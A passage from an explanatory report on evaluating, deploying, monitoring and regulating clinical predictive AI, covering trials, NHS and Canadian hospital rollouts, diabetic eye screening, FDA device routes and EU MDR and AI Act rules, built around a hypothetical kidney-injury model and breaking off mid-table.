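A before-and-after study is the cheapest option and the least reliable. One such study tested whether using AI weakens doctors' own skills. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months afterwards. The doctors may have become less vigilant, but the season had also changed, and the patients they examined without AI may have been different. The study design doesn't separate these explanations, so the finding should be tested in a trial.

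### Are randomised trials too slow?

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that conventional randomised trials are ill-suited to clinical AI. A trial typically takes a year or more, and by the end the developer may have updated the model or hospitals may have changed how they treat patients. They favour continuous monitoring together with adaptive platform trials, in which researchers add new versions of a model and drop old ones under rules fixed in advance.

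The argument that a change in the definition of sepsis during a trial would hopelessly confound it is weak, because both groups in a randomised trial would face the change at the same time. Guarding against such changes is one of the main reasons to have a control group. The change would, however, confound a before-and-after study.

The worry about outdated software is more serious, and MASAI is a fair case for judging it. Its final results appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled and cover version 1.7 of a product that has since reached version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two versions on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, and the two did equally well on interval cancers.

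This makes a loss of benefit less likely, but it doesn't show how radiologists will respond to the new version. A full trial followed by quick comparisons on stored images seems a reasonable way to handle updates, unless an update changes what clinicians are supposed to do. A new version of the stethoscope would also not have helped if doctors still found it awkward to use.

Much of the delay in MASAI came from waiting two years for interval cancers to appear. A kidney injury appears within days, so a trial of the kidney model could be much faster. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in injuries from 10% to 8%, it would need about 6,400 patients, and perhaps twice as many if it randomised wards instead of individual patients. Most hospitals could run a trial that large only by working together.

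Nobody can run such trials for thousands of models. Fosset and colleagues sensibly propose keeping them for new or high-risk models and letting low-risk models go ahead with monitoring alone if they have passed external validation and perform stably. Reiter, in *AI for Healthcare*, thinks benchmarks have a related limit, in that they can weed out bad systems but can't identify good ones. Regulators often ask for less than a trial, and Han and colleagues note that only a few of the nearly 300 AI devices then authorised in the United States had been through one.

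Some clinical models also stay in use for years. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was still widely used seven years after its release. If a two-year trial had begun at launch, hospitals would have had its results for five of those years.

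## What stops a working model inside a hospital?

Suppose the kidney model has passed external validation, and a hospital in another city wants to use it. The researchers can send their code, but someone has to connect it to that hospital's records, get it approved, decide who receives the alerts, pay for it and keep it working for years.

### Who owns the model after the grant ends?

*Missing infrastructure for real-world predictive AI impact* (Perry, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main barrier to deployment is now organisational. Major British public funders have awarded more than £170 million for predictive AI research over ten years, but a research grant pays for a project with an end date. If the law treats the model as a medical device, an organisation must become its legal manufacturer. That organisation must run a quality management system, watch for safety problems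 and remain responsible for the product as long as it is in use. Few research teams plan for this, and hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tend to be wary of the liability.

Two universities have registered as the manufacturer of a clinical model. Cambridge did so in 2020 for CanRisk, a cancer risk model that has since supported more than 3 million assessments, and Birmingham did so in 2025 for PsyMetRiC, which predicts heart and metabolic disease in young people with severe mental illness. Perry and colleagues want universities to set up permanent units that can do this for many models, funders to ask for a plan for clinical use before they pay for research, and governments to build national infrastructure for monitoring.

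These cases show that a university can own a model, but they are weak evidence that ownership made the difference, since CanRisk also had two decades of research behind it. Several people at the two universities co-wrote the paper, which acknowledges that there is little evidence yet on how well such units work.

### Installing a finished product

Much work remains even when a model already has an owner, as an English programme shows. In 2023 NHS England offered £21 million to 66 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, to install commercial AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) follows ten of the 12 regional networks that bought the software.

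The programme expected signed contracts by November 2023 and the first clinical use a month later. In the three networks the researchers studied most closely, contracts were signed in March, May and September 2024. Sixteen suppliers bid across the ten networks. Only two won, and some of the losers brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign on behalf of their hospitals.

Each trust then had to connect the software to its own systems for storing images and managing radiologists' work. These systems came from various suppliers, but one network had already standardised them and could do much of the work once for all its trusts. Trusts also ran their own security and safety reviews, many on their own forms, and some review committees met rarely. At one trust, the safety officer sped up the process by joining a project meeting to go through the risk assessment. Suppliers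 usually trained a few "super users", who then trained their colleagues.

By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the software on patients, and by June 2025, 43 were. In Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), a KPMG-sponsored article, an NHS England official puts the number at 64 in July 2026. Most trusts therefore did eventually use the software, but in June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, more than a third still were not using it.

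The fund averages about £320,000 per trust. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), the recorded costs of implementation were modest for a radiology department, but the records had notable gaps. Some trusts took IT specialists or clinicians away from their normal duties to manage the project, and these staff members' inexperience sometimes delayed it. The evaluators judged the software cost-effective, although the gain in patients' health was negligible.

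The kidney model would need a different set of connections, to laboratory results, prescriptions and nurses' observations. Someone has to match each input to the code that the new hospital uses for it, and check the units. American laboratories usually report creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, while British ones use micromoles per litre, so an American result of 1.2 would be 106 in Britain. If a model expects the American unit and nobody converts the British figure, it will treat a fairly ordinary result as a catastrophic one.

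### Six hospitals, one platform

Shared software can reduce this work. Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) write in *MHub.ai* that few outsiders use published imaging models because the file formats are awkward, installation is difficult and documentation is poor. They have packaged 30 such models so that each runs with the same command on images in the standard hospital format.

PACS-AI, a free platform installed at six Canadian hospitals, fetches new scans and returns results in the viewer that doctors already use. Kadoury and colleagues found that poor accuracy rarely held a model back. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, three models at the Montreal Heart Institute completed 515 of 607 jobs on angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. All 92 failures happened because the platform had fetched a study without the right kind of images.

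The team also audited the models waiting to join the platform. Some had missing files, and one was labeled with the wrong type of scan. Different versions of a standard programming library could also change a model's results, so the team now sends each model with ten test examinations that a hospital can use to confirm its copy gives the expected results.

Once the platform was running, adding a second angiogram model took only a configuration change. Over six months, the number of procedures in which Montreal clinicians looked at a result rose from about 50 to about 110 a month. By then the models were processing roughly 260 studies a month, so more than half of the results probably went unread.

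### Eye screening in Thailand

The best-known example of a good model that ran into problems in clinics is Google's eye-screening system in Thailand. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give an answer in ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

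For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses using a deep learning system at 11 clinics. Google had designed the system to reject images that were too poor to read reliably. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected 21% of their images. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each image for analysis, and one nurse with a slow connection screened only ten patients in two hours.

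The model itself was accurate in Thai clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The model detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked its results, and produced about as many false alarms as they did.

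One later programme dealt with the image problem by using a single type of camera and identical lighting throughout, and *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that 1,992 of its 1,996 images were good enough to read. But accepting more images can be a mistake. In an Indian trial run described in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders could not read the photographs of 50 eyes, many of which had cataracts, while the software rejected only four of the 50.

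*A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) proposes that clinics with slow connections run a small model on their own computer and upload only the images that need detailed grading. Its developers have so far tested this only on stored images.

Faster results can make patients more likely to attend a referral. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a randomised trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients who got an immediate AI result went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. A clinic with a bad internet connection may lose this benefit even if every AI result is correct.

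### How many alerts can a ward handle?

The kidney model gives 170 alerts per 1,000 patients at its 20% threshold. If a hospital admits 100 patients a day and a pharmacist spends 15 minutes checking each alert, the checks take more than four hours a day. That may be manageable for one model. Five such models would require about 21 hours of pharmacist time a day, even if each looked reasonable when the hospital approved it.

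A higher threshold reduces the work but misses more injuries, so the hospital should also consider how staff see the output. A pop-up interrupts whoever is at the screen, while a list sorted by risk lets the pharmacist review the highest-risk patients first and stop when time runs out. One of the English networks used the chest software to sort scans this way, labelling them "critical", "high" or "standard". Radiologists had to read all the scans anyway, so sorting them added little work.

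Sorting scans with AI helps patients only if the next step in their care can keep up. In a randomised trial reported by the London hospital trust UCLH (2026), AI sorting of chest X-rays made radiologists' reports faster but did not significantly shorten the time to a lung cancer diagnosis. The trial left the rest of the patients' care unchanged.

A model's typical errors should also affect how a hospital uses it. DeepRV, one of the Montreal models, checks for weak pumping by the right side of the heart. Only 28% of its positive results are correct, compared with 96% of its negative ones. Kadoury and colleagues conclude that it is better at ruling out the problem than confirming it, so an alarm for every positive result would be a poor design.

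### Why clinicians leave a tool unused

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, say that clinicians ignore tools that take too long, demand too much thought or interrupt how they already make decisions. They also think developers too often give doctors a ready-made conclusion when they need help with reasoning. They argue from earlier research rather than a new study, but their view fits the British stethoscope trial, in which an extra step was enough to put doctors off.

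In *Bridging the gap*, Binuya and colleagues asked breast cancer clinicians what keeps a working model from being used in a hospital, through 16 interviews and a survey of 146 people. The clinicians rated each factor's importance from 0 to 10.

| Factor in deciding to use a model | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Available online | 9 |
| Free to use | 9 |
| Any tests it needs are reimbursable | 8 |
| Formal regulatory approval | 7 |
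| Built into the electronic record | 6 |

Integration may have received a low rating, despite the effort hospitals put into it, because 137 of the 146 already used prediction models and a cancer doctor planning treatment can take a minute to fill in a web form. Nobody could fill in a form for every inpatient several times a day, so the kidney model would be useless without a direct connection.

Hostility to AI seems to be a smaller obstacle. Before the English chest software went live, some senior clinicians worried about who would be accountable for a missed diagnosis, and the training did not address this. But the later evaluation found that staff generally liked the software and valued it as a second pair of eyes.

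### Who pays?

Health insurers mostly pay for visits, tests and procedures, so a model earns money most easily when it performs a billable test. Automated eye screening has had its own American billing code since 2021, but the kidney model performs no comparable service that a hospital could bill for. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays hospitals a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, whether or not they use the model. A hospital would therefore have to recover the model's cost through shorter stays or fewer complications, and it can't know whether the model will achieve either without an impact study.

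In a public system, the government can pay directly. The Independent's *£20m artificial intelligence tech 'will speed up cancer diagnosis for millions'* (2026) reports new central funding to put chest X-ray AI in every English trust by 2029. Google has licensed its eye model to companies in India and Thailand, which aim to provide 6 million screenings over ten years at no cost to patients, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. Both programmes still need someone to cover their running costs.

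Publishing a model in full is good scientific practice, but it can make the model harder to sell. Perry and colleagues point out that funders often expect researchers to do this, which leaves an investor with little to protect. Anyone can use the published code for QRISK3, for example, so companies have more reason to invest in connecting the code to record systems than in improving the model.

Companies already connected to a hospital's systems have an advantage. A record-system vendor has the live data, a contract with the hospital and a place on the doctor's screen, so adding a model costs it relatively little. An outside developer has to start again at each hospital. Large hospitals also have an advantage, because much of the set-up cost is fixed. If that fixed cost were £200,000, a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year would pay £4 per admission in the first year, and one with 5,000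 would pay £40. *The Deployment Gap* summarises a study of 3,560 American hospitals in which the ability to exchange data was the strongest predictor of AI adoption.

Shared infrastructure could make deployment easier. The UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening* says giving AI access to images across several trusts costs up to £3.5 million per research study. The government plans to replace this approach with a single national platform, which will take about two years to build.

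### Monitoring a model that works

A hospital can track a model's inputs and outputs, clinicians' responses and patient outcomes. Staff can detect input problems earliest, because a missing laboratory feed or a changed unit shows up at once, while outcomes may take months. PACS-AI records the inputs, output, time and model version for every result, along with clinicians' responses, and its dashboard tracks approval ratings weekly. Over 13 weeks in Montreal, clinicians approved 498 of the 638 results they rated, and the most common complaint about the rest was that the model had missed something relevant.

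Ratings come from the cases that clinicians choose to rate, so a random sample is a better check of accuracy. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) had American eye doctors regrade about 1% of the patients whom Google's system had screened at 45 sites. The system had caught 97% of the most serious cases. For 13% of the sampled patients, the photographs were too poor to grade. The sample covered four and a half years, but a hospital would want to know about a fault much sooner.

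Many hospitals can't do even basic monitoring. The English programme required data before installation and every six months afterwards. But *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) had baseline figures from only eight of 11 networks. The information was often in separate systems that staff had to link by hand.

Good data can also mislead if the model is helping. Suppose the pharmacist's checks prevent half of the kidney injuries that the model correctly predicts. For every 1,000 patients, the hospital's figures change like this:

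| | Checks have no effect | Checks prevent half the flagged injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 170 | 170 |
| Alerts followed by an injury | 80 | 40 |
| Injuries without an alert | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model looks much worse because forty patients have avoided an injury. Retraining it on these data could harm patients, because it would learn that those with dangerous combinations of medicines and blood results often avoid injury. It would then stop flagging some of them, the pharmacist would stop checking them, and the injuries would return.

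The hospital can reduce this problem by recording which alerts led to a change in medicines and tracking the total number of injuries. Hiding the alerts for a small random group of patients would give cleaner data, but is hard to justify once a trial has shown that the alerts prevent harm.

Someone also needs the power to switch a model off. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose that each tool have named clinical and technical owners, a way to return to an earlier version, and conditions agreed in advance for suspending or retiring it. Nobody has yet tested this design in a hospital. Without such a plan, the decision may be left to chance, as when one English trust had to stop using its chest software because the supplier went bankrupt.

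## What does US regulation demand of medical AI?

A US hospital that wants the kidney model also has to ask whether it is legally a medical device. If it is one, the developer generally needs the FDA's permission before supplying it. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), AI is a device if its intended use is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA doesn't usually regulate software for scheduling, billing or general wellness.

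The kidney model fits that definition. In 2016, however, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations.

### Four conditions for an exemption

To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
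2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is the hardest for a neural network, because a doctor can't easily see why it gave a patient a high score.

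The statute is short, so a lot depends on how the FDA reads it. In its 2022 guidance, the agency took the strict view that software naming one specific diagnosis or treatment was directing the doctor, and so failed the third condition. It said the same of risk scores for a particular disease and of software for urgent decisions. This gave developers a perverse incentive to add inferior options. A program that recommended only the correct antibiotic was a device, but its maker might have avoided that status by listing two worse antibiotics beside it.

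The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. Software can now give a single recommendation if only one makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. It is still legally a device, but the FDA will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to make the developer follow the device rules. The agency also gives less weight to urgency, which now matters mainly because a clinician in a hurry can't check the software's reasoning.

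Three examples show where the line probably falls:

| Software | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year heart risk score | Exempt, or a device that the FDA leaves alone | A doctor can check the formula and has time to do so |
| Sepsis alert for inpatients | Device | Staff must act before they can review the basis |
| Software that looks for cancer on mammograms | Device | It analyses a medical image |

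The heart score is the easiest to defend because, according to MedTech Dive, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices gives a cardiovascular risk score as an example of the lowest-risk kind of activity.

Developers of sepsis alerts have acted as if the law were less clear. Epic released its sepsis model without FDA authorisation, while Prenosis obtained authorisation for its sepsis software in 2024.

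The kidney model falls in between. It forecasts an injury within two days, so the pharmacist has time to think. If each alert shows which medicines and blood results raised the risk, the developer has a reasonable case for an exemption. The case would be much weaker for a neural network that gave the same warning without an explanation, even if it predicted better.

### Three routes to market

The FDA puts devices in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market by the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. For software that reads medical images, the evidence is usually a test on stored scans labelled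 by experts, sometimes with a study of radiologists reading scans with and without the software. The FDA can ask for a clinical trial but seldom does.

A 510(k) compares a product with an earlier product, which may never have been compared with usual care. A long series of products can therefore be cleared, each based on the one before, without anyone showing that patients are better off.

The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The maker has to provide enough evidence for the FDA to judge the device safe and effective under a set of rules, which then apply to later devices of the same type. In 2018 the FDA used this route to authorize IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease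 and gave a correct negative result for about 90% of the others. Later eye-screening products could use it as their predicate.

Premarket approval is the most demanding route. It applies to Class III devices, such as those whose failure could kill someone, and normally requires clinical trials. Very few AI devices have gone through it.

A maker that significantly changes a cleared model normally has to make a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan is meant to make this easier for software that needs regular retraining. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

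For the kidney model, a plan might allow yearly retraining on recent records. It could require each new version, before it is used on the wards, to reach an AUC of at least 0.80 on patients from three hospitals, with between 90 and 110 observed injuries for every 100 predicted. The plan could also let the maker adjust the intercept for a ward where injuries are rarer, but it could not let the maker adapt the model to another disease.

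The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### The evidence behind 1,500 devices

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive.

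*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 FDA-approved AI devices. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that none had been done for 218 (24%), and were unclear for the other 180. Of the 505, only 41 (8%) had a prospective study, which follows new patients, and 12 (2%) had a randomised one.

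An older review, *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021), is more informative about the number of test sites. It covered 130 devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, all the reported testing used data collected before the study began. For 93, the documents did not report testing at more than one site. The lack of reported multi-site testing is more worrying because models often lose accuracy at a new hospital.

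Both reviews relied on public summaries, and the FDA sees more than it publishes. The true figures are probably better than the reviews report, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device has to rely on the same summaries.

Some devices are also recalled soon after they go on sale. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. A recall may involve only a software fix, so these numbers do not measure how many patients were harmed.

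Sources disagree on whether any of the authorised devices is generative. The government spokesperson said that none is. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, that uses a language model. Innolitics says the product adds a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the two accounts may differ only over what "generative" means.

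### Testing software like a doctor

Medical software is usually tested by running it on a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA thinks this may be impractical for generative devices because the range of possible inputs and outputs is too large. The agency's August discussion paper sets out a different approach and asks 26 questions to gather comments on it.

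The paper begins with risk, which the FDA would judge on two axes. One is how independently the device acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives some of the FDA's examples:

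| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would not treat an instruction as less directive because it includes "talk to your doctor." It would also look at whole conversations, since a chatbot may start with general information and end up telling a patient what to do. Sending either everyone or too few people to the emergency department would count as a failure.

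The competency tests are modelled on the way doctors qualify. Doctors pass exams that cover only some of the cases they might meet, work under supervision and go through periodic checks. A generative device would likewise first be tested on benchmarks covering safety, clinical skill and performance across patient groups. One benchmark would test whether the device can identify questions it can't answer reliably, and false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. The tests would assess the finished product, including its prompts and safeguards, not just the underlying language model.

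The next step is what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. The options, from least to most rigorous, are stored data from real patients, a silent trial, conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

Covington points out that the FDA has not said which generative tools count as devices, how the proposal's two axes relate to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz adds that the agency has not explained how a maker should set the pass mark for a device whose answers vary.

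None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. FDA published a similar paper on other kinds of AI in 2019, and took years to issue the main guidance.

### Can monitoring replace testing?

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a generative device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

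Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through the FDA, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch covers one version of a product and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The Coalition for Health AI instead wants the FDA to keep rigorous review before launch and strengthen monitoring as well, according to Targeted News Service.

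Suppose a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 2,000. A test of 1,000 conversations before launch has about a 61% chance of finding no such case, so Innolitics is right that advance testing can miss rare failures. Monitoring after launch can miss them too. If patients have 100,000 conversations with the device each month and clinicians review a random 1%, the clinicians also see 1,000 conversations. They have the same 61% chance of finding no dangerous advice in the first month, when about 50 patients would receive it. Monitoring works better if it concentrates on risky conversations or if a second program screens every conversation, an idea the FDA asks about. But monitoring can only find errors after patients have been exposed to them.

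The FDA would make manufacturers responsible for the monitoring, perhaps with help from hospitals and others. Many American hospitals do not report monitoring the predictive models they already use, which is a poor starting point for a system that depends on monitoring. Lenz doubts that the trade will happen, because the FDA has offered it for other devices and then, in her experience, been reluctant to follow through.

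The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters disagree on much else. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general ability that no test could establish. It would rather test each task a device is meant to perform. It also fears that small differences in how a maker describes a product could lead to very different requirements, and that companies would design their products around the boundaries as a result.

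The Chamber and the FDA also differ over tools for patients. The agency is considering whether to treat them as riskier, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what happens between the output and a decision. This argument is persuasive for a tool that helps someone prepare questions for their next appointment, but not for one that tells them at home how much insulin to take.

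*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to bear responsibility for these devices' safety. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job.

The FDA may also let outside organisations run some of the tests, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, had already opposed a similar idea. It argued that outside laboratories might duplicate the FDA's work without the knowledge to judge a product properly, RAPS reports.

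### Models that hospitals build themselves

The device rules suit companies that sell a finished product, but many clinical models don't come from such companies. More than half of the American hospitals with predictive AI have developed some of it themselves, and an academic medical centre may run dozens of models that it never sells. If the kidney team works for such a hospital, its model might legally be a device, but preparing an FDA submission for each model and each major revision would heavily burden a small data team. Hospitals have mostly used their own models without seeking FDA review.

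Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, which summarises his 2026 article, he thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

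Regulators have good reason to ask for different evidence from hospitals that build their own models. A company has to show that its product will work in other organizations, while a hospital can test a model on the patients it will serve, run it without showing clinicians the output, and switch it off the same day if it fails. But the same people would often build the model, test it and decide whether to keep it, so a separate regime would need some outside check. It would also need a rule for models that spread to other hospitals. If the Ohio hospitals where Duke's researchers tested Sepsis Watch adopted it, Duke would look much more like a manufacturer.

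### What a record system must disclose

The federal health-IT office also requires some openness about predictive tools, whether or not they are medical devices. It certifies electronic record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to avoid losing some Medicare payments. Since January 2025, a company whose certified system includes its own predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about that tool. These include its purpose, its training data, whether anyone has validated it externally, and how often its developers update it.

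Outside researchers could find little information about Epic's first sepsis model, and these rules could have helped. But the rules require disclosure to the system's users, not to the public, and they set no minimum accuracy. A company can comply while reporting that nobody has validated its tool externally.

In December 2025 the office proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider programme of deregulation, and it accepted public comments until February 2026. The requirements remain in force unless a final rule removes them. Removing them would save developers some paperwork, but hospitals would lose a simple way to find out whether anyone has tested a tool elsewhere.

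### Too strict or too lax?

People who think regulation blocks useful tools can cite the products companies avoid building. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies concentrate on administrative work because nobody wants to be the test case. The FDA seems to accept that some of its requirements get in the way. Its TEMPO pilot lets makers of selected digital health products sell them without prior authorisation while collecting data on real patients. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

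However, Levy Friedman complains mainly about unclear rules, and clear but demanding ones might satisfy the same companies. Her account is also based on impressions from legal practice rather than a count of abandoned products. Companies also name official obstacles other than the FDA. In a response to the health-IT office about speeding up AI adoption, AdvaMed (2026) blames outdated Medicare laws and regulations for keeping AI and other new technology from patients.

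Regulation also can't explain why most published models never get an external validation. Researchers can do one on stored records without FDA clearance, and many of these models are simple scores that would probably qualify for the decision-support exemption anyway.

The evidence that regulation lets weak tools through is stronger. It includes the small number of prospective studies behind authorised devices, the frequent lack of multi-site testing, and early recalls. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. In comments on an earlier FDA request, AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules already cover monitoring and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive.

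Epic's first sepsis model, the worst failure described so far, had never been through FDA review. It was used in hundreds of hospitals, yet software that reads a single type of scan at a few clinics needs clearance. Basing the requirement on what software analyses and how a clinician uses it makes some sense, but does not account for how many patients the software affects.

Even so, a 510(k) review might not have stopped the model, because a reviewer who accepted Epic's definition of sepsis might have found nothing wrong with the company's own test results.

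## What do European and British rules demand of medical AI?

A company that wanted to sell Epic's first sepsis model in the European Union today would need a certificate from an outside body. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021 and covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. It has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. (A sister regulation covers tests on blood and other samples, including software that mainly interprets their results.)

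The AI Act, a 2024 law on AI in general, adds a second set of duties for most of the same products. Those duties don't apply yet, and the EU may exempt medical devices before they take effect.

### Rule 11

The MDR puts devices in class I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest risk to highest. Rule 11 classifies most diagnostic and decision software by the harm that a decision based on its output could cause.

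| What the decision could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Any lesser harm | IIa |

Software that monitors bodily processes falls in class IIa or IIb, and the rest is in class I.

The kidney model informs decisions about medicines, and a missed injury can make a patient seriously ill, so its maker should probably plan for class IIb. A ten-year heart risk score would be at least class IIa in Europe, although the FDA would probably not regulate it. Rule 11 classifies software by how severe the harm could be, not how likely it is, and does not lower the class for a formula that a doctor can check on paper.

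Under the older EU directives, most software was in class I, where makers certify their own products. Software that was already on sale in May 2021 can stay on sale under those rules until the end of 2028 if its maker applied for a new certificate in time and hasn't changed the product significantly, so some products in European hospitals have never had an outside check.

### What the certificate covers

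The maker of a device in class IIa or above needs a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has authorised to certify devices. The kidney team would pay one to audit its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests, changes and withdraws products. The notified body also reads the technical file of every class III device, but for most devices in the middle classes it reads only a sample of the files. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years, then audits the maker every year. The certificate lets the maker put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU, but the maker can still face claims under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

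The file has to include a clinical evaluation, which EU guidance divides into three questions for software. The kidney model's maker would have to show that the blood tests and medicines used as inputs are related to the risk of kidney injury, that the software processes them correctly, and that its predictions are accurate for its intended patients.

Published papers and tests on stored records may be enough to answer all three questions. The MDR requires a new study in people mainly for implants and class III devices, and it allows exceptions even for those. Under the guidance, giving accurate information can count as the benefit of software. So a European certificate, like an American clearance, doesn't mean that anyone has run an impact study.

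Outsiders also find it hard to see what evidence a notified body accepted. The MDR requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices, and most medical AI is neither. In 2020, Van Leeuwen and colleagues in the Netherlands looked for published evidence on 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology and found no peer-reviewed paper for 64 of them. Only 18 had evidence of a possible effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs. Vendors had helped write or fund about half of the papers.

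Those products reached the market before the MDR applied. In the group's 2025 follow-up, 66% of 173 products had at least one paper. That is an improvement, but a hospital considering one of the other 34% has to rely on the notified body's assessment or ask the vendor for evidence.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act treats medical AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. A model that Rule 11 puts in class IIa or above is therefore normally high-risk under the AI Act, while one in class I normally isn't.

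The EU AI Act covers only software that counts as AI, and the European Commission's guidance excludes some simple statistical predictors from that category. A short regression score might therefore fall outside the Act even though a neural network that does the same job is covered.

In practical terms, the maker of the kidney model would have these duties:

| Duty | What it could mean for the kidney model |
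|---|---|
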